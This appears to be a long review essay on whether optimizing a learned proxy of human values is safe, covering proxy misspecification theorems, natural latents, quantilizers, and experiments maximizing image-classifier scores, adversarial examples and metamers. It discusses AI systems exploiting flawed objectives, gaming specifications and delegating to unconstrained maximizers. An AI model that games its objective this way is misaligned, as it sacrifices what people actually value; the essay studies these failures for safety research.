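Uncertainty might also help. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. Neth's model leaves out uncertainty for simplicity, but the theorem still applies if each feature stands for its expected value. Uncertainty might make a system careful about the features in its proxy, but it gives the system no direct reason to protect a feature that the proxy ignores.

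A concept can also include a feature but give it too little weight. In the two-feature example, optimizing a proxy that gives y half its proper weight still achieves 97% of the best true value, and optimizing one that gives it a tenth achieves 76%. At a nineteenth or less, y falls to its floor, as it would if the proxy left it out. The weights don't need to be exact here, but including every feature is not enough.

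Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved a general version of this last point. They considered proxies that rise with every feature people care about but may trade the features off differently than people do. Optimizing such a proxy must end in a state where no feature can rise without another falling. Some of these states may be terrible, and for each one there is a proxy that leads to it. In their example, a restaurant AI cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction, but ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They proved that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

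### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to have the system hold every unmentioned feature constant. In the two-feature example, with y fixed at 3, the optimizer stops at a true value of 6.58, which is 99% of the best possible. But they expect it to be difficult for designers to make a system leave alone a large number of features that nobody has listed.

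The other remedy is to change the proxy as optimization proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as roughly the true value gained by using a little more of the budget on it. When x is 4 and y is 2, a small increase in y uses a quarter as much of the budget as the same increase in x, so y is four times as sensitive. Switching the proxy to y would then send the optimizer back towards a balanced state. They proved that if people keep updating the proxy to include the most and least sensitive features, and all the others stay constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

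If the other features can change, the guarantee is weaker. People can still ensure steady improvement for a while by choosing the most sensitive features, but only if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for them to react. If it might waste resources, only switching it off immediately is certain to do no harm.

Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this remedy requires. To know which features are most sensitive, they would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value. If they could do that, they could optimize true value directly. A less demanding approach is to stop whenever things get worse, but people would still have to notice the decline, which may be delayed or have other causes.

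This reply is decisive against the exact procedure when nobody can measure the missing feature, but it is weaker when people can recognize the feature and only the model's concept lacks it. An ecologist who saw the plantation would notice at once that it had only one species. Robotics researchers have tried to use such reactions. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) describes robots that estimate how well the features they know explain a person's corrections, and treat a poor fit as a sign that a feature is missing. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a way to tell whether the robot lacks a feature or has learned it badly, so that the person knows what to teach.

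These methods fail when the robot's existing features happen to explain the corrections. If every forest that an ecologist marks down for lack of variety also has sparse tree cover, the model can attribute the low marks to tree cover and detect no problem.

### How soon the damage comes

All these theorems concern only the state in which optimization ends. They don't establish how long it takes to get there, or how long the true value rises first. A system might do good for decades before it starts to sacrifice the missing feature, or it might sacrifice that feature in its first step. Neth accepts this limit and notes that predicting the short run would require stronger assumptions about how the optimizer moves.

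*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) connects the damage to capability instead of time. They observe that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been benign. In their model, a system with a fixed objective about outcomes becomes catastrophic only when it is very capable, and limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The two-feature example has a similar best stopping point, where the true value is 6.58. That point can't be found from the proxy alone, because x keeps rising while the true value falls.

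## Two learners with almost the same concept, and how much selection the match survives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a proxy that is already wrong. An earlier question is how far apart two learners' concepts can be when both predict the same world equally well. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, one learner's concept nearly determines the other's, and they measured the remaining difference in bits. The difference can be very small in ordinary cases, but a separate calculation shows that such a match often survives only a little searching.

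### When one learner's concept fixes another's

Two learners, Alice and Bob, make observations that come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the pictures from two cameras in opposite corners of a room. Each learner's model of how the pictures arise contains a latent, which is a variable that neither camera records directly, such as what is in the room. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of pictures, which Wentworth and Lorell call agreement on observables. Their latents may still be completely different.

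A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if, once you know the latent, knowing one part doesn't help you predict the other. For example, early rolls of a loaded die help you predict later ones only because they reveal how the die is loaded, so they don't help if you already know the loading. A latent is redundant if you can work it out from either part alone, in the way that you can tell a bicycle's colour from any small patch of its frame.

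A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure the same temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can't learn anything more about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk.

The main theorem is that if Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so it consists of information that the two parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, because otherwise X₁ and X₂ would still be correlated given Bob's latent. So Bob's latent must contain the information in Alice's.

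So if Alice uses a natural latent, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. If both use natural latents, each determines the other, and they have the same concept under two names. Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially mediates, or X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, which is the definition of redundancy.

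Often no natural latent exists. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) points out that the usual measure of correlation gives the number of bits two variables share, but not whether any single variable carries those bits. Even when an exact natural latent does exist, one percent of noise is enough to destroy it, according to *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), the source of the two-camera example. So in practice we have to rely on the approximate version of the theorem.

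### The approximate version, in bits

One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A latent's redundancy error is the uncertainty about it that remains after seeing only one of the two parts. Its mediation error is the amount of information that the parts still carry about each other once the latent is known. For two parts, the theorem becomes:

uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's ≤ mediation error of Bob's latent + 2 × redundancy error of Alice's latent

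The three terms on the right come from a short argument:

1. Suppose someone knows Bob's latent and also sees X₁. Their uncertainty about Alice's latent is at most one redundancy error, because X₁ alone nearly settles it.
2. Now take X₁ away. The uncertainty grows by however much X₁ was adding to Bob's latent.
3. X₂ also nearly settles Alice's latent. So what X₁ was adding is almost entirely information that X₂ has too, and the part that X₂ lacks is at most a second redundancy error.
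4. Bob's latent leaves X₁ and X₂ sharing no more than the mediation error. Adding the three amounts gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias (its chance of landing heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is essentially whether most flips came up heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. Bob's latent is the exact bias, and Alice's is the median of the first 1,000 flips.

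The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch usually has the same median as the first. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, averaged over all possible coins. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound drops to 0.058 bits, a derivation Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

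### From bits to disagreements

Suppose someone uses Bob's latent to guess Alice's answer to any yes-or-no question, such as whether something is a tree. If a guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, there is one bit of uncertainty about her answer. If the chance of error is smaller, the uncertainty in bits is at least twice that chance. For example, a 10% chance of error means 0.47 bits of uncertainty, well over the minimum of 0.2. The average rate of disagreement therefore can't exceed half the average uncertainty, so with an average of 0.12 bits, the guesses differ from Alice's answers at most 6% of the time.

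The worst case is concentrated uncertainty, where 12% of cases are 50/50 and the rest are certain. If every case were equally uncertain, 0.12 bits would allow only about 1.6% disagreement. In the coin example, the median of a batch and the true direction of the bias disagree about 1.3% of the time.

These figures assume the best possible translation from Bob's latent to Alice's concept, which may be hard to find. *Natural Abstractions* makes this criticism of the whole research programme. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so their output may contain complete information about the input without helping anyone recover it. An AI's latent could contain the human concept in the same way.

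The review also objects that the results depend on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If the parts are the particles' positions, X₁ and X₂, they share information, because each position reveals which side the other particle is on. But the particles can be described equally well by their midpoint and the distance between them, and in the review's example these two numbers share no information. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the division. The theorems also don't show that neighbouring natural abstractions are far apart, which matters for anyone trying to pick out the right one.

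### What a search does to a 6% disagreement

Wentworth and Lorell don't consider optimization, so the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose a fraction p of ordinary options are disputed, meaning that the AI's concept includes them and the human concept doesn't. Suppose also that the AI's score ranks the disputed options above all the others. A search that draws n options at random and keeps the highest-scoring one then avoids a disputed option only if none of the n is disputed. The chance that it ends up with one is

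1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Options compared | If 6% are disputed | If 0.01% are disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.01% |
| 17 | 65% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

Such a match holds up in a search through somewhat fewer than 1/p options. For p = 0.06, 1/p is only about 17. Making the disputed options 600 times rarer allows a search about 600 times larger, but no fixed level of agreement is enough for searches of every size. To keep the chance of a disputed winner below 1% in a search through a million options, p would have to be about one in 100 million.

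The 6% bound counts disagreements in both directions. If half of them are options that the AI's concept wrongly excludes, only the other 3% can be wrongly selected, and the search can be about twice as large before the same thing happens.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with similar arithmetic. A language model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the third answer has a superficial feature that raises its score. Across randomly sampled answers, score and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, and the average acceptability is 0.74. Keeping the highest-scoring of four answers raises that average to 0.84. With 19 answers, it falls below the average for a random answer, and with 100 it is 0.47, because the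 third answer is then selected most of the time.

### Where the disputed cases lie

The conclusion here depends mostly on the assumption that disputed options score highest, which is false in the coin example. The median of a batch is unreliable only for coins that are almost fair. Even a coin that lands heads 55% of the time gives the wrong median in fewer than one batch in a thousand.

Suppose someone wants a coin that favours heads, and from 50 coins picks the one with the most heads in 1,000 flips. The winner will typically land heads about 98% of the time, and will practically never be a coin that favours tails. Searching harder moves the choice further from the coins on which the two concepts disagree, so the mismatch is harmless however many coins there are.

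A different search with the same concept selects the disputed coins. A cheat might want a coin that only just counts as favouring heads, to avoid suspicion. Among many thousands of coins, the best by this standard will show 501 heads in 1,000 flips, and there is a 47% chance that it really favours tails. The concept and its error rate in ordinary cases are the same as before, and only the score used to choose the coin has changed.

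The county that ends up with plastic trees has the same problem, because it searches for the cheapest thing that counts as a tree. A search for the most typical trees would stay among cases that people agree on. So a designer needs to know how many disputed cases there are and where they rank under the score. An error rate in bits gives only an upper limit on their number.

### States that neither learner has seen

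Unlike Alice and Bob, a real AI and its makers may disagree on observables. They may agree closely about parks and woodland but make quite different predictions about a world that nobody has seen and that only a powerful optimizer could bring about. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a world.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post in the same programme, shows that the guarantee can fail badly when the agreement is only approximate. In its example, a channel sends a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

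For Alice, the message is very nearly a natural latent, because it appears at both ends. For Bob, the two ends have nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits on the standard measure, but their latents differ by a million bits.

Several readers replied that one should expect this because Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, with each nearly certain of something the other considers almost impossible. They added that two systems trained on slightly different data needn't differ in this way. The post suggests that the standard measure may be the wrong one. A later addition proves a limit on how far the latents can differ if both learners construct them by a particular method, though the limit gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

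The example doesn't describe a typical pair of learners, but it is more relevant to a strong search, which can bring about states that both learners considered very unlikely. The errors in the theorem are averages over ordinary experience. If a set of states has a total probability of one in a million, complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no concept in those states adds only a millionth of a bit to the average error. So a match could be nearly perfect by this measure and still fail in the states that the optimizer reaches.

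### Choosing at random from the top of a trusted set

If a match survives only a limited amount of selection, one response is to select less. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a system with an adjustable limit on selection. It starts from a trusted distribution over options, such as the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the options by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the trusted weights. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring option in the distribution.

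The guarantee takes three steps to derive:

1. Suppose the trusted distribution picks option a with probability P(a). The quantilizer picks it with probability P(a)/q if it is in the top fraction, and otherwise never picks it. (An option on the boundary gets something in between.)
2. So no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.
3. Let each option have some harm, which is zero or more. Expected harm is the sum of each option's probability times its harm. Every term has grown at most 1/q-fold, so the total has too.

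The argument doesn't depend on what the harm is, so it applies even to harms the designers never thought of. Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions a person might take in some job would lose the company $1 million, and the rest would lose nothing. Imitating a person has an expected loss of $100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected loss of at most $10,000, even if the proxy ranks the ruinous actions first. A maximizer would then choose one of them every time and lose the full $1 million.

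Taylor also proved that quantilizers get the highest expected score of any method with this guarantee. The guarantee limits how likely each option can be, so the best method makes the highest-scoring options as likely as the limit allows.

Taking the best of n samples from the trusted distribution has a guarantee of the same form, because it makes no option more than n times as likely. Much of the safety therefore comes from sampling only from that distribution. A maximizer that searches everything physically possible may find an option that a person would never take, and then no multiple of the trusted distribution's risk limits the harm.

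The guarantee also helps little if the trusted options are often bad. When 6% of them are disputed and score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a disputed option 60% of the time. Getting this below 10% would require q above 0.6, which is hardly any selection.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also warns that users will be tempted to lower q, because doing so seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. The earlier proxy, which overrates one option in 100,000 by 20 points, illustrates this. Suppose the true worth of the trusted options follows a standard bell curve.

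| Fraction q | Chance of an overrated option | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 3.54 | 3.34 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 5.59 | 3.59 |
| 1 in 100,000 | practically 100% | about 20 | about 0 |

Each cut in q raises both the score and the true worth until q reaches one in 10,000. The next cut raises the score far more than any other, but loses all the true worth that selection had gained.

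When the mismatch is harmless, a cautious choice of q lowers the true worth of the result. In the example of a million options with the light-tailed proxy, the highest-scoring option had a true worth of 4.77, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would average 2.61.

Marklund and colleagues argue for limiting capability when the proxy carries too little information about the true objective. In their model, a sufficiently capable maximizer does worse than an agent that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits about the true objective. With fewer bits, some proxy still helps if the agent optimizing it is constrained enough, but designers would have to find both that proxy and the right constraint.

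### What the trusted set has to be like

A natural source for the trusted distribution is a model trained to imitate people. But imitation has errors of its own, and a low q multiplies these along with everything else. If the imitator does something that no sensible person would do once in 10,000 times, and the proxy happens to favour it, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may do it 10% of the time. (Chatbot training often uses a related safeguard, a penalty for straying from the original model.)

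For a quantilizer to be safe, ordinary human actions also have to be fairly harmless. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. Suppose half the trusted options have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. These effects cancel out on average, so imitation is fine. But if the proxy happens to rank the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always causes the harm and never the benefit. It only doubles the expected harm, as its guarantee allows, but it also loses the benefit that offset the harm under imitation.

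Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this matters. Carey splits true performance into the proxy's score and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part of the trusted behaviour averages no worse than −k. If the hidden part is never positive, so that the proxy can overrate options but never underrate them, then

expected true performance ≥ expected score − k/q

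and no other method has a better guarantee. If hidden benefits can be unlimited but hidden harms can't, either imitating or maximizing has a better guarantee than anything in between. If both can be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee at all.

Which assumption is realistic depends on the task. *When to Use Quantilization*, a forum version of the argument, says that unlimited effects in both directions are the better model for a fully general, autonomous system, because even ordinary actions can have vast consequences later. Quantilizers would then have no guarantee in the setting where people worry most about strong optimization. For narrower tasks, the post leaves the question to be answered by experiment.

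Carey's experiments used three simulated tasks in which the proxy was deliberately wrong. In one, a program had to drive a car to a finishing line, but its proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, a player could raise the score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The trusted behaviour came from humans playing the tasks.

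In all three tasks, the system trained to maximize the proxy did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, because trapping the ball could only make the true result worse than the score. The experiments are therefore good evidence that staying close to human behaviour avoids the worst results of a bad proxy, but weak evidence that quantilizing adds much to imitation.

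The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time, so it weakens when choices are repeated. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share each minute, and the trusted distribution makes each equally likely. With q = 0.5, the program can always pick whichever scores higher, which at most doubles the likelihood of either. Over 50 minutes, though, it can be certain to make a particular sequence of trades that the trusted distribution would produce once in a quadrillion tries. Applying the limit to the whole sequence would restore the guarantee, but the trusted distribution would then have to cover entire plans.

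One of those plans might be to hand the task to a maximizer, which could do well on the quantilizer's proxy. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the trusted distribution gives such delegation a low probability. *Embedded Agency* expresses less confidence about systems that improve themselves or build successors, because a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successor a quantilizer too.

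## Image classifiers pushed to their most confident examples

An image classifier is a neural network that scores a picture for each category it has learned, such as "cat" or "toaster". Its categories agree closely with ours on photographs, and anyone can search for the pictures with the highest scores and look at them, so classifiers offer the most direct test of premise 3. If a search for the highest "cat" score ends at a picture of a cat, the mismatch between the classifier's concept and ours is benign for that search, but if it ends at coloured noise, the mismatch is exploitable.

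### Typical faces and the most cat-like cat

Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, using examples of descriptions that leave one thing out. If a description of human values omits boredom, for instance, the best future that fits it might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that systems trained on examples rarely make errors of this kind. Grace notes that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but a child drawing from memory is more likely to leave out the nose than a trained system is. Grace shows eight computer-generated portraits, without picking the best ones, and finds nothing badly wrong with any of them. Grace once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but expects developers can make such failures rare.

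Grace argued in the earlier essay *But exactly how complex and fragile* that a learned impression of a face may be imperfect and still be very much like a face. The essay set off a wide debate about whether a slightly wrong AI would ruin the future. Face generators have improved since then. According to the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, the most realistic generated faces no longer have obvious flaws and fooled even super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces.

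Realistic generated faces are good evidence that learning from examples avoids crude omissions. But a face generator turns random numbers into pictures that resemble its training photographs, so it produces typical faces rather than searching for the most facelike picture possible. It is like a quantilizer with q = 1, which does no selecting. An AI that optimizes a concept of human values needs a score that is still accurate for the highest-scoring options, and even many typical examples don't provide one. Similarly, someone could write any number of ordinary essays without being able to tell which of a million essays is the best.

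A reader of Grace's earlier essay therefore proposed testing instead whether the image that most strongly triggers a cat classifier looks like a cat to us. If it does, the best future according to a learned concept of value might, by analogy, also be good by our standards.

Defenders of the faces argument reply that nobody has to use a learned concept by searching for the examples that score highest on it. Many modern image generators combine a model of what pictures usually look like with a score for how well a picture fits the request, and an AI could choose plans the same way. This is a reasonable design, but like a cautious quantilizer, it would pass over excellent plans that are unlike anything in the training data.

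### How to climb a score

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Gradient ascent starts from any such list, which can be a photograph or random noise, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the picture's "cat" score.
2. For each of the 150,528 numbers, compute how fast the score would rise if that number increased. The list of these rates is the gradient.
3. Move every number slightly in the direction that raises the score.

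Training a network relies on the same kind of calculation, except that training adjusts the network's internal settings and leaves the pictures alone.

This is a much stronger search than comparing random options. Suppose for simplicity that the score is a weighted sum of the image's 150,528 numbers, with weights that follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that we change every number by the smallest amount an ordinary image file can store. People can barely see such a change, if at all. If each number is randomly raised or lowered, the effects on the score mostly cancel. If each number is changed in whichever direction raises the score, the effects add up, and the score moves about 310 times as far as it typically does with random changes. The best of a million random patterns would move the score only about 5 times as far as a typical one.

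Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) noted in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that researchers had several competing explanations for classifiers' errors and no consensus. One common explanation is that, over small distances, real networks behave much like weighted sums.

### Small changes to a photograph

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network give a wrong answer, but that still looks ordinary to people. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a picture of an apple, with barely visible noise added, that a classifier confidently labels a toaster.

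These errors arise partly because networks use informative patterns that people don't. Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that trained a classifier only on adversarial examples. In a two-class version, photographs of birds would be faintly altered until a network classified them as bicycles, then labelled "bicycle", and photographs of bicycles would be altered and labelled "bird". To a person, every label would be wrong. Yet a new network trained only on such adversarial examples did well on unaltered photographs, so the faint patterns must contain real information about what a photograph shows. A network's concept of a bicycle can therefore be accurate on photographs partly because of patterns that nobody would count as part of being a bicycle.

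Adversarial examples alone don't show how the cat test would turn out. The person making one restricts the search to pictures close to a photograph of an apple, so any picture it finds with a high "toaster" score has to be a mistake. Without that restriction, the search could also find pictures of actual toasters, which might score higher. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the attack on the apple is a case of adversarial Goodhart, while an unrestricted search for the highest score is a case of extremal Goodhart. If only an opponent could find a classifier's errors, a system that just searched for high scores might never encounter them.

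### Unrestricted search in ordinary networks

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran a free search of this kind. Starting from random photographs and from noise, they altered images to maximize single components of a network's last internal layer. The network scores each category by adding up these components, with different weights for each category.

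In ordinary networks, gradient ascent easily made a component large, but the resulting pictures usually meant nothing to people. Many still looked like the starting picture, and others contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out. The search was not designed to find errors or to stay near a photograph, so optimization can expose these networks' errors even when no opponent is looking for them.

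Published pictures of a network's features are often much prettier than those an unrestricted search produces. Engstrom and colleagues explain that researchers who make such pictures, a practice called feature visualization, usually restrict the search. They may shift the picture at random between steps, or allow only pictures that a separate generator can produce. These restrictions improve the picture's appearance but make it hard to know how much of it comes from the network. Even with these restrictions, the features in the last layer of ordinary networks rarely corresponded to anything recognizable.

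If the AI in a value-targeting plan really maximizes its concept, the unaided search is the more relevant comparison. The aided search is closer to a plan that keeps the AI near familiar options.

### Networks trained against the search

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks. For each training photograph, a search finds the small change that makes the network do worst, and training then pushes the network towards the right label despite that change. In other words, ordinary training minimizes the average error on photographs, while adversarial training minimizes

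*the average over photographs of the largest error that any change of size ε or less can cause*

Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values in the picture. The designers choose ε small enough that the change wouldn't affect a person's answer.

Engstrom and colleagues repeated their search on adversarially trained networks and got recognizable features, again without any restrictions to improve the pictures. A given component produced the same kind of feature whether the search started from a photograph or from noise, and photographs that strongly activated the component also contained that feature. Adversarial training had covered only small changes to images, but its benefits extended to pictures very different from any photograph.

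Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues came closer to the cat test in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) by maximizing a classifier's score for a whole category. The resulting images showed recognizable animals and objects, and were varied enough for the classifier to be used as an image generator. The method made success easier by starting each search from a random blur with roughly the colours and layout of photographs in the target category, and by keeping the search within a set distance of that starting point.

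The pictures are recognizable, but the Inception Score, a standard measure of image quality, overrates them, which is a small Goodhart effect in itself. The score is higher for pictures that another classifier labels with confidence. These pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. On another measure, which compares generated pictures as a group with real ones and gives better pictures lower scores, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures do well on the Inception Score because patterns that raise one classifier's confidence often raise another's.

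A search can also reveal which features a classifier uses to recognize a concept. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, then altered images of horses to maximize the "zebra" score. Usually this added stripes, but with one kind of adversarial training it changed the background. They suggest that a classifier given too easy a task may rely on backgrounds instead of animals. Such a classifier may do well on ordinary photographs, because horses and zebras tend to appear in different surroundings. Adversarial training couldn't correct this because it covered only changes much smaller than replacing a whole landscape.

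In these experiments, ordinary networks therefore failed the cat test, while adversarially trained ones mostly passed. However, gradient ascent only finds a picture whose score no small change would raise, so a stronger search might find a very different picture that scores higher and looks like nothing recognizable.

A network's accuracy on photographs was a poor guide to whether people would recognize the images it scored highest. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the classifier behind Santurkar and colleagues' pictures correctly labelled only 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. A network whose labels match people's less often on ordinary photographs can still match their judgment better on its highest-scoring images.

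### Attacks that change what people see

If a network's concept matched the human one closely enough, the smallest change to an image that altered the network's answer would also alter a person's. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an early sign of this in a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained adversarially to read handwritten digits. An attack had to erase part of a 9's loop to make the network read it as a 4 or a 7, and people would read the altered digit the same way the network did.

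Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo later tried this with photographs. They trained classifiers to resist changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them with changes of size up to 30. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and the largest possible difference is 388. The attacks changed both the classifiers' labels and the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. So the search had found directions in which human perception is easy to shift, using only the network.

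*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a classifier by Stanislav Fort and a colleague that receives each picture at several resolutions and has to give consistent answers across them. To turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack on this classifier added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and gave it spikes. The essay concludes that concepts like ours do emerge from photographs, but only if the network's design includes a constraint of this kind.

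These results bear on a disagreement about whether training can remove these errors. In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that learned concepts would keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would remove them if the network was large enough and had enough data. Davis sees Gaziv and colleagues' experiment as some evidence for Christiano's view, but not proof that the problem is solved.

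### Pictures that a network can't tell apart

A maximizing search finds only the highest-scoring inputs, but researchers can use metamers to test how much inputs can differ while a network still treats them as the same. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same yellow. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks. They recorded a network's activity at one layer as it processed a photograph. Then they started from random noise and used gradient descent (the same procedure, but minimizing instead of maximizing) to change the noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that layer. Every later layer then matched too, so the network gave the new picture the same label as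 the photograph.

People saw these pictures, mixed with natural ones, and assigned each to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They did well on metamers from early layers, because those layers keep most of a picture's detail. Their accuracy fell layer by layer and was close to guessing for the last layers. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise. Accuracy fell this way for all ten standard vision networks in the two main experiments, which had 22 and 21 participants.

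Feather and colleagues checked that the matching had worked. Correlations between the network's activity for a photograph and for its metamer were typically close to 1, and small differences in match quality didn't explain which metamers people recognized. They found the same decline in networks that had learned without labels and in two speech recognition networks, where 20 listeners had to pick a word from 793.

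For an optimizer, these metamers are like the plastic trees, because the network scores some patches of noise exactly as high as a photograph of a dog. If noise is easier to produce than pictures of dogs, a search with limited resources will produce noise, for the same reason that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimizer gives up features its proxy leaves out. The experiment shows that much of what people need to recognize a dog makes no difference to the network's late layers, but it doesn't show that noise would score highest.

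Engstrom and colleagues had run a similar test by changing one photograph until the network's last-layer activity matched its activity for another. The result still looked like the starting photograph in ordinary networks, but came to look like the target in adversarially trained ones. Feather and colleagues found that changes to training and design could make metamers from late layers more recognizable, but people still recognized them much less often than natural pictures for every network they tested. Some of these changes didn't make networks more robust by the usual measures, so resisting attacks is partly separate from being insensitive to the same differences as people.

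They also found that people were more likely to recognize a network's metamers if other networks recognized them too, so much of the mismatch is specific to each network. Using a second network to check the images that the first classifies most confidently would catch such errors. It would help less with adversarial examples, which often fool several networks at once.

### Whether larger or more human-like networks close the gap

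Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and the evidence on scale is mixed. Five of Feather and colleagues' ten vision networks had trained on more pictures than the others, but people still couldn't recognize their late metamers. On a different measure, larger networks have come closer to people. When a picture has the shape of one thing and the texture of another, people identify it by shape about 96% of the time, while earlier classifiers relied much more on texture. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites 87% for ViT-22B, a vision network with about 22 billion adjustable settings. Other commenters ask whether size caused the improvement, since researchers had also changed the networks' design and training, and point out that large networks still have adversarial examples.

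In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining gap between human perception and a network with adversarial training, which earlier work had found matched human metamers best. They started from a photograph, altered features at an early, middle or late layer, and adjusted the size of the change according to whether a participant could still tell the altered picture from the original. People were less sensitive to changes in early-layer features, which concern fine visual detail, than to changes in late-layer features, when changes were measured relative to how much each feature varies across photographs.

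Kamao and colleagues conclude that this network matches people less closely in low-level processing than in high-level processing. That is mildly encouraging, because whether something is a cat depends more on high-level features. But attacks on ordinary networks also exploit fine detail that people overlook. The experiment tested only one network, so it doesn't establish whether the gap shrinks as networks grow.

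### No errors in 20 million tests

Gilmer and colleagues' paper, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, tests whether a network's errors can be made so rare that no search could find them. It uses a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The network is given a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and has to determine which sphere the point is on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 and are in 500-dimensional space, so each point is a list of 500 numbers.

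A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet gradient ascent found points on the spheres that it misclassified. The nearest one found from a random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network had no training data away from the spheres, and it confidently assigned some points there to the inner sphere even though they were more than 2 from the centre.

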